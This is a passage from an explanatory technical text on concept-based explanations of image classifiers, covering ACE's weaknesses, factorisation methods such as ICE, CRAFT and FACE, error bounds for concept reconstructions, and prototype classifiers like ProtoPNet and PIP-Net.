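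Someone listing concepts for basketball would probably begin with the ball, the hoop and the court. TCAV could have confirmed that jerseys were important, but only after somebody suspected it. ACE could find jerseys without anyone suspecting they mattered, because they recur in the photographs and form a cluster. Other classes gave less worrying surprises, such as the lights ranking above the seats for carousels.

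Jerseys ranked above the ball because a nudge towards them raised the class score in a larger share of the photographs. TCAV scores ignore the size of an effect, so the ranking doesn't show that the network relies more on jerseys than on the ball. To find out whether sensitivity to jerseys causes mistakes, someone would have to run the test that ACE's result suggests, using photographs of a basketball without players, or of players in similar jerseys with no ball.

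### Keeping and removing the top concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues checked the rankings on 1,000 new photographs from the same 100 classes. They cut the photographs into segments and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar examples. When they showed the network only the segments from the top five concepts, it reached about 80% of its original accuracy. When they removed those segments instead, it misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly before.

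These are large effects, but five concepts can cover a lot of a picture, especially if some of them are large segments. Counting concepts doesn't distinguish between removing an important part of the van and removing most of it. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, therefore measured accuracy against the share of pixels hidden. They tested a ResNet-50 on 500 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, including police vans. When they started from a fully hidden picture and revealed concepts in ACE's order, accuracy was close to random. Their own method did much better, though it had the advantage of ranking concepts separately for each photograph, while ACE uses one ranking for the whole class.

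*FACE* (2025) compares ACE with three later methods on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The insertion score is the network's average accuracy as the researchers add concepts, starting with the most important. The deletion score is the average loss of accuracy as they remove concepts in the same order. ACE scored 0.69 for insertion, against 0.91 to 0.97 for the later methods, and 0.51 for deletion, against 0.48 to 0.89. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the later methods add and remove concepts directly in the activations, while ACE's concepts are regions of the picture. But together with Grobrügge and colleagues' result, they suggest that ACE's top concepts are less sufficient for a correct answer than the original test implied.

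### Pictures stitched together from patches

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether a model can recognise an object from its parts without their usual arrangement. For each class, they made 100 pictures by placing segments from the four most important concepts at random on a blank background. A picture for the police van class might show a tyre above a piece of lettering.

The network classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras and ocean liners, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. This fits other research that found image classifiers rely heavily on textures and small local features, and much less on overall shape than people might assume.

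The experiment is better evidence about the network than about ACE's ranking. A fair amount of the structure may survive the cutting, because a segment covering a fifteenth of a photograph can contain a whole small object. Ghorbani and colleagues also report no comparison with pictures stitched from low-ranked concepts, so we can't tell how much of the success depends on choosing the top four, since almost any piece of a zebra has stripes.

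### Grey backgrounds and stretched patches

Inception-V3 was trained on whole photographs, but ACE gives it stretched cut-outs on a grey background. A strip of lettering 120 pixels wide and 30 pixels high becomes a square, making its letters four times as tall relative to their width. Ghorbani and colleagues report that this works well in practice, but say the method suits networks that can handle changes of scale and proportion. Grobrügge and colleagues consider both the stretching and the grey filling sources of noise.

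There is good evidence that a filled-in background can mislead a network of this kind. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and had a ResNet-50 classify them. Once a quarter of a picture was covered, the predictions had little to do with its content. The network increasingly chose a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant regions were covered first.

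Jain and colleagues scattered black squares over pictures. They did not test ACE, which surrounds a single patch with grey. Their results still make it plausible that a patch's outline affects its activations, and that ACE therefore sometimes groups patches by shape instead of content. In their tests, training the network on partly blacked-out pictures reduced the problem, but that does not help explain a network that is already in use.

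Leaving the surroundings in place would cause a different problem. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) explains that a segment's activations would then include information from outside the segment. In a late layer, a tyre's activations could reflect the rest of the van, and ACE might group tyres with doors because both occur on vans. The later method CRAFT avoids the filling by using rectangular crops, but it still resizes them.

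The grey background may also affect the TCAV scores. The code that Ghorbani and colleagues released uses whole photographs as the random pictures TCAV needs for contrast, so the linear classifier can separate them from a cluster's patches partly by the grey. The vector for "tyre" would then point partly towards "cut-out on a grey background". All the clusters share this component, so it may not change their ranking much. But it could help a meaningless cluster pass the significance test, because any set of cut-outs differs systematically from whole photographs. Comparing each cluster with random cut-outs would be a fairer test.

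### Letting the network judge what is similar

ACE treats two patches as similar if they produce similar activations. An advantage is that the groups reflect the network being explained, but they make sense to people only if similarity in activations resembles similarity as people judge it. Ghorbani and colleagues rely on earlier research that found this resemblance in networks trained on ImageNet.

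It may not hold for other networks. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) describes an attempt to use ACE on networks trained on CIFAR, which contains tiny photographs, and QuickDraw, which contains sketches. The clusters showed almost no consistency and mixed background patches with unrelated parts of objects. The researchers attribute this to the lack of ImageNet training. The images may also have contributed, since a patch of a tiny photograph has few pixels to stretch, and SLIC had trouble dividing sparse grey drawings into meaningful segments. The failure matters to anyone with a specialised dataset, whichever explanation is right.

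The user also has to choose the layer. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several and found that earlier layers were better at matching colours and textures, and later ones at matching objects. They chose "mixed_8" as a compromise. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses the layer "mixed4c" by default and sorts the patches into 10 clusters instead of 25. Users with different settings can get different lists of concepts for the same class, and ACE provides no measure of which list describes the network better.

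The segmentation also does not adapt to the layer. In ResNet-50, the region of the image that can affect a single activation grows from 43 pixels across in the first stage to 435 in the last, which is wider than the image. *Visual Concept Connectome* reports that the patches ACE finds cover about 2% of the image at every stage. Patches this small may suit an early layer that responds to textures, but they cut up the larger arrangements that a late layer can respond to.

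### One cluster per patch

K-means assigns each patch to exactly one cluster. In the worked example, the patch with a tyre and some lettering had activations of (4, 3), which is 0.6 times the tyre centre plus 0.4 times the lettering centre. K-means assigns it to the tyre cluster, so the explanation of that patch omits the lettering.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a ResNet-50's activations could be reconstructed from the concepts alone. The relative error was 0.66 with k-means, which replaces each set of activations with the nearest centre, and 0.57 with a method that allows mixtures of concepts. But k-means gave more repeatable concepts. Across different samples of the images, the difference between the extracted sets of concepts was 0.08 for k-means and 0.14 for the other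 method. Repeatability matters for an explanation because people have little reason to trust a list of concepts that changes with the sample.

The lost detail also affects the network's predictions. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) passed reconstructed activations through the rest of the network. The predictions matched the originals less well when the activations were reconstructed by clustering than by either of two methods that allow mixtures. These comparisons test clustering without ACE's segmentation and filters, so they isolate the effect of the one-cluster rule. Zhang and colleagues' method (ICE) and CRAFT both drop the rule and describe activations as sums of several concepts.

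### What ACE throws away

Dividing each of 50 photographs into 15, 50 and 80 segments gives about 7,250 patches. ACE keeps at most 40 from each of 25 clusters, or 1,000 in total, so it discards at least 86% of the patches before calculating any scores. Many of the discarded patches show the same things as the ones it keeps. But Zhang and colleagues point out that information may be lost in the discarded patches and in the distances between the remaining patches and their cluster centres, and ACE has no way to measure how much. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, raise the same concern about removing outliers.

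The filtering seems to keep most nonsense out of the final list. Ghorbani and colleagues found a few incoherent concepts, but none among the five most important for any of the 100 classes. Real concepts that are missing from the list are harder to identify. Suppose 5 of the 50 police van photographs have a photographer's watermark, and each watermark falls in one segment at each of the three resolutions. The resulting cluster of 15 patches, from a tenth of the photographs, would fail all three conditions for keeping a cluster, even if the network classified those five photographs by the watermark alone. ACE is well suited to finding a misleading feature that is present in 48 of 50 photographs, like the jerseys, but it can easily miss a rarer one.

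### Concepts that don't fit in a patch

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE finds only concepts that exist as groups of pixels, and that more abstract ones may be hard to extract. Better segmentation doesn't necessarily solve this. Grobrügge and colleagues' method uses a modern segmentation model that outlines objects much more accurately than SLIC, but according to *ConceptScope* (2025), the method typically finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", and struggles with textures, colours and kinds of aircraft. *ConceptScope*'s own method doesn't depend on segmenting the image, and also finds states such as "landing" and "flying".

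ACE does better on textures and colours, because its small segments often contain little else. It found asphalt and the colour blue, for example. But whether an aeroplane is landing depends on its position relative to the ground, which no single patch of the aeroplane or the runway shows.

Medical images contain concepts of this kind too. Two of the ten clinical readings for Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays describe narrowing of the space between the bones, which a radiologist judges by the width of the gap. If ACE cut out the gap and stretched it to full size, a narrow gap and a wide one could look almost the same.

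## How are concepts found as directions inside the network?

ACE assigns each patch to a single cluster, but methods without this rule can describe a patch's activations as a weighted sum of several concepts. Each concept is then a direction in activation space, like a TCAV concept vector, except that an algorithm finds it without labels. Researchers can add the weighted concepts together and compare the sum with the original activations to see how much the explanation leaves out.

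### Writing activations as a sum

Suppose a layer has three activations, and an algorithm must describe three patches with two concepts. It could use the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2).

| Patch | Activations | Amount of (2, 1, 0) | Amount of (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Lettering | (0, 3, 6) | 0 | 3 |
| Tyre and lettering | (4, 3, 2) | 2 | 1 |

The third patch is 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 2) = (4, 3, 2). A person who looked at the patches would call the first direction "tyre" and the second "lettering". As matrices, with one row per patch, the same calculation is A = UWᵀ:

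```
   A            U          Wᵀ
 4 2 0         2 0       2 1 0
 0 3 6    =    0 3   ×   0 1 2
 4 3 2         2 1
```

The rows of Wᵀ are the concept directions, and U holds the amounts. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) takes only A and the number of concepts as input. It searches for U and W without negative entries that minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², half the sum of the squared differences between A and its reconstruction. One way to do this is to alternate between improving U with W fixed and improving W with U fixed. The fit above is exact, but A normally has thousands of rows and perhaps 2,048 columns, so 25 concepts can only approximate A.

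K-means fits the same scheme if each row of U contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative numbers and picks directions at right angles that capture as much of the variation as possible. This makes the approximation more accurate, but a patch may then contain "minus two" of a concept, which is hard to picture. NMF only adds concepts together, and it suits networks like ResNet-50, whose activations at this stage are never negative.

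To describe a new patch, the algorithm keeps W fixed and looks for the amount of each concept that best reproduces the patch's activations. For a patch with activations (2.5, 1, 2.5), the best amounts are 1 and 1, which give (2, 2, 2). The two concepts can't express the remainder, (0.5, −1, 0.5).

### ICE: factorising feature maps

Zhang and colleagues' ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) applies NMF to the network's activations for whole photographs, with one matrix row for each cell of the feature map. ResNet-50's last convolutional stage has 49 cells, so 1,000 photographs of a class give a matrix with 49,000 rows. Because ICE doesn't cut patches out of the photographs, it avoids ACE's stretched patches and grey backgrounds.

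Each concept has an amount in each of the 49 cells, and these amounts form a rough map of where the concept is. To show what a concept means, ICE picks the photographs with the highest average amount of it and highlights the regions where it is strong.

After this stage, the network only averages over the cells and takes a weighted sum, so ICE can calculate how much each concept adds to the class score. It multiplies the concept's average amount by a weight, which is the dot product of the concept's direction and the class weights. Suppose the class weights for "police van" are (1, 0, 2) and the new patch is the whole image. The tyre direction then has a weight of 2 and the lettering direction a weight of 4, so one unit of each gives a score of 2 + 4 = 6. The network's own score, apart from a constant, is 2.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2.5 × 2 = 7.5. The explanation misses the 1.5 points that come from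 the remainder.

At the last layer, these weights are the same for every image. At earlier layers they vary between images, so ICE has to use an average. Zhang and colleagues prefer the last layer partly for this reason. They also expect its concepts to be more meaningful.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PCA and NMF reproduced the network's predictions better than clustering did. PCA came closest, and NMF was nearly as close but fell behind as the number of concepts per class grew from 5 to 50.

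The researchers then asked 157 online workers to match a highlighted image region to one of five concepts, each illustrated with example pictures. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

PCA reproduced the predictions best, but people found its concepts the hardest to match. People matched NMF's concepts significantly better than clustering's only on Inception-V3. NMF's main advantages are therefore that it loses less information than clustering and produces more concepts that people can recognise than PCA does.

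Zhang and colleagues also suggest replacing the end of the network with the approximate version when an explanation has to be exact. The model then actually uses the calculation over the concepts, as in a concept bottleneck. This replacement lowered accuracy by 2–5% for NMF and PCA with at least 30 concepts per class. But the accuracy test was somewhat lenient, because only the top five classes counted as possible answers.

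### CRAFT, step by step

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) returns to patches. Fel and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the top and at the bottom of a picture as different concepts. That is hard to reconcile with ICE's use of the same directions in every cell. A better reason for using patches is that a cell in a late layer can receive information from the entire photograph, while the activations for a crop depend only on what the crop shows. CRAFT works as follows:

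1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, including those it assigns wrongly. Leaving out the mistakes could hide the network's biases.
2. Take random rectangular crops and enlarge each one to the full input size. Many networks see crops during training, so these pictures are less unusual for them than ACE's cut-outs.
3. Run the crops through the network to a late layer and average the activations over the cells. Each crop becomes one row of A.
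4. Factorise A with NMF, using 25 concepts. The crops with the largest amounts of a concept serve as its examples.
5. If a concept is hard to understand, take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorise their activations at an earlier layer. This splits the concept into sub-concepts.
6. Measure the importance of each concept with Sobol indices.
7. For an individual image, draw a map of where each concept lies.

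Late layers tend to represent all images of a class similarly, which can merge several concepts into one. Step 5 addresses this problem, since an earlier layer may still separate them. When Fel and colleagues asked people whether a crop fitted the sub-concept or its parent better, most chose the sub-concept.

The heatmap in step 7 requires the derivative of a concept's amount with respect to each pixel. The amount is the solution of a small optimisation problem, and no simple formula gives it, so CRAFT uses the implicit function theorem to find the derivative from the conditions that the solution satisfies. CRAFT can then apply any ordinary heatmap method to the concept's amount instead of the class score. The resulting maps have the same weaknesses as the chosen method.

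In Fel and colleagues' opening example, a ResNet-50 classifies a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, and an ordinary heatmap doesn't explain why. CRAFT finds two influential concepts in the photograph, which the researchers call "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in images labelled "shovel", partly because people often wear ski pants to clear snow. For "chain saw", the concepts include the engine and the blade, but also jeans and a human head. The researchers named the concepts by interpreting example crops, and they acknowledge that some concepts are hard to name and that people may see what they expect to see.

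### Ranking concepts by their effect on the score

Unlike TCAV, CRAFT takes the size of a concept's effect into account. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and computes the class score Y. After many repetitions, it estimates the total Sobol index

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all M except Mᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y).

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every concept except i stays fixed. In the police van example, one unit of each concept gives Y = 2M₁ + 4M₂. The variance from each concept is proportional to the square of its contribution. The index is therefore 4/20 = 0.2 for the tyre and 16/20 = 0.8 for the lettering, whereas TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1.

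The index also includes interactions. If the score were M₁ × M₂, so that each concept mattered only when the other was present, both would have an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The indices then add up to more than 1, because the interaction counts towards both. However, variance has no sign, so a concept that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it.

Fel and colleagues tested the rankings by removing concepts from the reconstructed activations, starting with the most important, and recording the fall in the class score. They also tested insertion, starting with no concepts and adding the most important first. They ran both tests on a ResNet-50 with 100,000 ImageNet images and repeated them with five random seeds. Ranking concepts by Sobol indices instead of TCAV scores made the class score fall faster during deletion and rise faster during insertion. The same was true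 when they extracted the concepts with PCA or one of two other methods instead of NMF.

This is good evidence that Sobol indices rank a given set of concepts better than TCAV scores. The comparison somewhat favours Sobol indices, because both the index and the test measure how the score changes when a concept shrinks or disappears. Neither test shows that the concepts are the right ones, since both rankings use the same set. Fel and colleagues also ran CRAFT on a network with random weights. The concepts changed drastically and mostly reflected colours, so CRAFT's usual concepts depend on what the network has learned.

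### Are the concepts sufficient?

A list of concepts may not be enough to explain a model's predictions, even if every concept in it is important. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of its concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows all but one of the concept values can still only guess the answer.

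They define the completeness of a set of concepts as

(best accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (model's accuracy − accuracy of guessing).

In the example, the full set has a completeness of 1, and the set missing one concept has a completeness of 0. To estimate the best accuracy that the concepts allow in a real model, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to convert concept values back into activations, which they feed into the rest of the original model. If a model recognises 50 animals with 90% accuracy and guessing is right 2% of the time, a completeness of 0.9 means that the concepts alone support about 81% accuracy.

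The researchers also search for concepts that maximise completeness. Their training objective rewards directions that lie close to a group of similar patches, so that people can recognise them, and penalises directions that resemble one another. They tested the method on artificial pictures with 15 possible shapes, only five of which affected the answer. People who saw example patches for five discovered concepts identified all five relevant shapes. The average was 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with a patch-based version of ACE. Only eight people judged each method, but the result supports using the model's predictions to guide the search, since irrelevant shapes form clusters as easily as relevant ones.

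On the animal photographs, the method found 70 concepts, or 53 after the researchers removed near-duplicates. It achieved higher completeness than the alternatives, and much higher than a version without the completeness term. Because it finds concepts across all classes at once, it can show which concepts different classes share. For example, a grass texture was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

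Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for completeness among the concepts. They add the concepts one by one in every possible order and average how much each one raises completeness. In the odd-number example with two concepts, the first concept added doesn't raise completeness and the second raises it by 1. Each concept is second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

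A set of concepts can have high completeness and still be hard to understand. The converter, a network with 500 hidden units, could use small differences between concept values that a person would ignore, as f does in a leaky bottleneck. Yeh and colleagues point out that if a set of concepts is complete but makes no sense to people, the model may be relying on something hard to explain.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

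A single direction may not be enough to represent some concepts. A tyre seen from the side and one seen at an angle might produce activations that point in different directions, and a method that allows only one direction per concept would have to blend them or treat them as separate concepts. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) instead represents each concept as a subspace, such as a plane, which contains every combination of several directions.

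To find the subspaces, MCD writes each cell's activations as a combination of as few other cells' activations as possible. Cells that help to reconstruct one another probably lie in the same subspace, so MCD groups them. It then applies PCA to each group to find its main directions and estimates how many the group needs.

MCD adds one more subspace for everything at right angles to all the concepts. As long as the concepts' directions are linearly independent, any set of activations φ splits in exactly one way into a part φˡ for each concept and a leftover part. If w stands for the class weights at the last layer, then

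φ · w = φ¹ · w + φ² · w + … + leftover · w.

In the police van example, the tyre contributes 2, the lettering contributes 4 and the leftover contributes 1.5, for a full score of 7.5. Repeating this calculation for each cell gives a heatmap of how much a concept contributes in each part of the image.

The contributions of the concepts and the leftover add up exactly to the score even when the concepts are meaningless, because the leftover includes whatever the concepts miss. The share of the prediction that the named concepts cover is therefore more informative. Vielhaben and colleagues report that MCD needs significantly fewer concepts than one-dimensional methods to reach a given share. This is partly because each MCD concept can have several dimensions, so five concepts with ten dimensions each cover as many directions as 50 one-dimensional concepts. The shorter list is easier to read,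 but each concept in it can include more varied content.

### What a good reconstruction guarantees

Methods like ICE and CRAFT choose concepts that reconstruct the activations well, while users want to know whether the concepts account for the predictions. Kůr and colleagues proved in 2026 that the two are connected:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

All three errors are root-mean-square averages over a set of images. The reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and those rebuilt from the concepts. The fidelity error is the difference between the model's original output and its output for the rebuilt activations. The completeness error is the smallest difference from the original output that any function of the concept values could achieve, so it measures information missing from the concepts. It compares predictions with the model's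 outputs, whereas Yeh and colleagues' score compares them with the correct answers. The constant L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations.

The second inequality follows from the definition of L. The first holds because rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the network is one function of the concept values, and the best such function can't do worse.

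In a small example, two images have activations (2.5, 1, 2.5) and (2, 2, 2). Each contains one unit of "tyre" and one of "lettering", and the rebuilt activations are (2, 2, 2) for both. With class weights of (1, 0, 2), their true scores are 7.5 and 6, and L is the length of the weight vector, √5, or about 2.24.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness error | The best single answer for both images is 6.75, which is off by 0.75 each time | 0.75 |
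| Fidelity error | √((1.5² + 0²) ÷ 2) | 1.06 |
| Reconstruction error | √((0.5² + 1² + 0.5² + 0²) ÷ 2) | 0.87 |
| L × reconstruction error | 2.24 × 0.87 | 1.94 |

Kůr and colleagues measured how loose the bound is for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. They used 5, 25 or 50 concepts from five methods, including NMF, PCA and a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns a dictionary of directions). The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer, and about a tenth after the last convolutional stage. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect the class scores. After the last convolutional stage, errors in different cells also partly cancelled out.

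The gap between the first two errors was smaller. Training a new function to predict the outputs from the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%. The concept values therefore seemed to lack most of the information that the explanations missed, although a different function might recover more of it.

The bound is too high to be useful if the reconstruction is poor or L is large. For earlier layers, L is usually estimated by multiplying the limits of all the later layers, which can greatly overestimate it. Because the errors are averages, they can be low even when a few images have large errors. Even a small change in the scores can change the predicted class when two classes have similar scores.

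The bound doesn't show that the concepts mean anything, either. If someone declared each of the 2,048 activations a concept, the reconstruction would be perfect and all three errors would be zero, but the explanation would be no easier to understand than the network.

Kůr and colleagues also examined whether the contributions of individual concepts add up to the output. Three common ways to measure a contribution are to add the concept to an empty image description, remove it from the full one, or multiply its amount by the gradient. If the activations are a weighted sum of concepts and the rest of the network is linear, as in ICE, the three measures agree. The contributions also add up exactly to the rebuilt output, so the only error is the fidelity error. When the researchers rebuilt the activations with a nonlinear method, the measures could disagree. Their error bound for this case was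 250 to 700 times the actual error, so it is of little practical use.

### FACE: fitting the predictions as well

NMF treats equally accurate reconstructions as equally good, even when they affect the prediction differently. In the police van example, leaving out the remainder (0.5, −1, 0.5) lowers the score by 1.5. Leaving out a remainder of the same length that affected only the second activation would not change the score, because that activation has a weight of 0.

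FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction) adds a term to the objective for this purpose:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q).

Here p and q are the class probabilities that the network computes from the original and the rebuilt activations, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, and λ sets the weight of the new term. *FACE* compares its method with ICE and CRAFT on correctly classified photographs. For the class "train" in COCO, the network predicted the right class from CRAFT's rebuilt activations 40% of the time and from FACE's 100% of the time.

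The main comparison on ImageNet uses a ResNet-34, ten classes and 25 concepts per class. Its insertion and deletion scores measure accuracy, while CRAFT's own tests measure the class score.

| Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (mean squared) | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
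| Deletion score (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |

*FACE* reports the best insertion and deletion scores on all three datasets and for both networks, even though its reconstructions are usually less accurate than those of ICE. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the KL divergence on ImageNet was 0.22 for FACE, 0.40 for CRAFT and 0.47 for ICE. The absolute differences between p and q add up to at most √(2 KL), so a low divergence limits how far the probabilities can shift. At 0.22 the limit is 0.66, out of a possible 2, so the probabilities may still change noticeably.

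*FACE* argues that a low reconstruction error alone provides no such guarantee. Kůr and colleagues' result shows that this claim is too strong. L is fixed for a given network, so a small enough reconstruction error does limit the change in the network's scores. The argument still holds in practice, because the reconstruction error isn't small with only 25 concepts.

It is less clear that FACE's advantage comes from the new term. In a test on ImageNet, the KL divergence was 0.302 for every tested value of λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. The term has practically no influence at 10⁻²⁵, so it seems to have made no difference to the divergence at 10⁻⁵ either, the value *FACE* uses in some of its ImageNet experiments. Larger values raised the divergence, to 0.42 at λ = 0.1 and 1.74 at λ = 10⁵, although the term is meant to reduce it. Some of FACE's advantage may therefore come from other parts of the procedure,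 such as how it starts and when it stops. However, replacing the term with the squared difference between class scores lowered the deletion score from 0.89 to 0.82, which is some evidence that the term helps.

*FACE* includes no study with people, so it is also unknown whether fitting the predictions makes the concepts harder to recognise.

### Different explanations of the same network

Factorisation can have more than one solution. Suppose every patch shows both a tyre and lettering, and the only activations are (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4). The tyre direction (2, 1, 0) and the lettering direction (0, 1, 2) reconstruct them exactly, with amounts of 2 and 1 for the first patch and 1 and 2 for the second. But the two activations themselves also work as directions, with each patch containing one unit of one concept and none of the other.

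| Directions | Explanation of the first patch's score of 8 |
|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) | 4 from "tyre" and 4 from "lettering" |
| (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4) | 8 from "mostly tyre, some lettering" |

All the errors in Kůr and colleagues' bound are zero for both explanations, so they can't be used to choose between them. A patch showing only a tyre would rule out the second pair, because describing it would require a negative amount. But there is no such patch if the two things always appear together in the photographs.

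The starting point of the search can also matter a great deal with real images. For the class "golf", *FACE* compared random starting values with values that a standard method derives from the activations. The deletion score was 0.39 with the random values and 0.92 with the derived ones, a larger difference than between ICE and FACE in the main comparison. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's solutions may not be unique, but they take the small variation between their runs as a sign of stability. However, they measured that variation in the deletion and insertion curves, and different sets of concepts could produce similar curves.

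The user's choices also affect which concepts are found. When the number of concepts increases, PCA keeps its earlier directions and adds a new one, but NMF finds a new set, so a concept from a list of 10 may not appear in a list of 25. *FACE* found that insertion and deletion scores improved up to about 25 concepts and then levelled off, which makes 25 a reasonable choice but doesn't show that the network contains exactly 25 concepts. Choosing an earlier layer can split a concept into several, as CRAFT does deliberately. Patches wider than about 60 pixels gave better scores in *FACE*'s tests, but larger crops hide fine detail.

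These differences can affect what a user concludes about a network. For the same ResNet-34 and the class "rabbit", CRAFT ranks the head first and FACE the fur on the body. For a network that recognises grey hair, CRAFT ranks hair first, ICE the forehead and FACE facial features. *FACE* treats its own concepts as the ones the model relies on, because they score better on insertion and deletion. But those scores measure how a whole ranked list of concepts affects accuracy, and the label "facial features" is someone's interpretation of a few crops. A more direct test would be to change only the hair colour in a set of portraits and see whether the network's answer changes.

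## Can a classifier decide from a few selected patches?

ICE, CRAFT and FACE explain networks that are already trained. A classifier can instead compute its answer from patches, so the patches it displays are part of the calculation. Unlike a concept bottleneck with labelled concepts, such a classifier needs only class labels for training.

### ProtoPNet: comparing a bird with stored patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, describe ProtoPNet, which identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with stored examples called prototypes. For a new photograph, it works as follows:

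1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with 128 to 512 activations.
2. The model compares every cell with every prototype. A prototype is a vector as long as one cell's activations, and each of the 200 species has ten of them. If d is the distance between a cell and a prototype, their similarity is log((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. The 49 similarities for one prototype form a similarity map, from which the model keeps only the highest value.
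4. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these highest values.

With ε = 0.0001, a cell identical to the prototype has a similarity of 9.2. The similarity falls to 4.6 at d² = 0.01 and to 0.7 at d² = 1. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a red-bellied woodpecker's head had a similarity of 6.5 to a stored woodpecker head, and its wing 4.4 to a stored wing. If both prototypes have a weight of 1, they add 10.9 to that species' score.

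Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together. It penalises wrong answers, pulls at least one cell of each photograph towards a prototype of the photograph's own species, and pushes all its cells away from the prototypes of other species. During this stage, each prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species.

After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any real image. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the activations of the nearest cell from the training photographs of its species. Each prototype then corresponds to a patch of a real photograph, which the model can display. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection doesn't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and the two highest species scores are far enough apart.

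The third stage adjusts the weights, pushing those that connect a prototype to species other than its own towards zero. This makes the model less likely to classify a bird as one species because it doesn't look like another.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets from six standard networks and tested them on photographs cropped to the bird. Their accuracy ranged from 3.5 points lower to 2.9 points higher than that of the same network without prototypes. The best single ProtoPNet reached 80.2%, and adding up the scores of three raised accuracy to 84.8%. But even a single model has up to 2,000 prototypes, all of which can contribute to a score, so its decision doesn't depend on only a few patches.

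### PIP-Net: fewer and more consistent prototypes

ProtoPNet's training groups patches by class, so patches that look different can end up with the same prototype. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with cartoons in which children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A model could learn a single prototype for the sun and the dog, because both indicate the same class.

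PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. It takes two altered versions of the same picture, for example with different colours, and learns to assign matching cells to the same prototype. Each cell has a probability for every prototype, and these add up to 1. The loss for a pair of cells is the negative logarithm of the dot product of their probabilities. If both cells have a probability of 0.9 for one prototype and 0.1 for another, the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If both are split evenly between the two prototypes, the loss is 0.69, so a low loss requires both cells to put most of their probability on the same prototype. A second term requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images. Without it, the model could reduce the loss to zero by assigning every cell to the same prototype.

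To classify an image, PIP-Net takes each prototype's highest probability over all cells as its presence score. For each class, it multiplies the presence scores by weights and adds them up. The weights can't be negative, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class. Classes can share prototypes, and training pushes most weights to zero.

Nauta and colleagues compared the models on images of birds. They also measured how often the ten image patches most similar to a prototype contain the same body part.

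| Model | Species accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Relevant prototypes found per image | Same body part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 46% |
| PIP-Net with ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 65% |
| PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-tiny | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 93% |

The best PIP-Net finds ten prototypes in an average image, but only four of them support the predicted species. Part of its advantage over ProtoPNet comes from ConvNeXt, a newer network, but the version with the older ResNet-50 also gives far shorter explanations than ProtoPNet.

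If no relevant prototype is present, every class score is close to zero and PIP-Net can leave the image unclassified. With a threshold that accepted 95% of cat and dog pictures, a model trained on pets accepted 0.9% of car pictures and 12.9% of bird pictures. Because PIP-Net uses only the highest probability, it can't count how many times a part appears, so it can't distinguish classes that differ only in that number.

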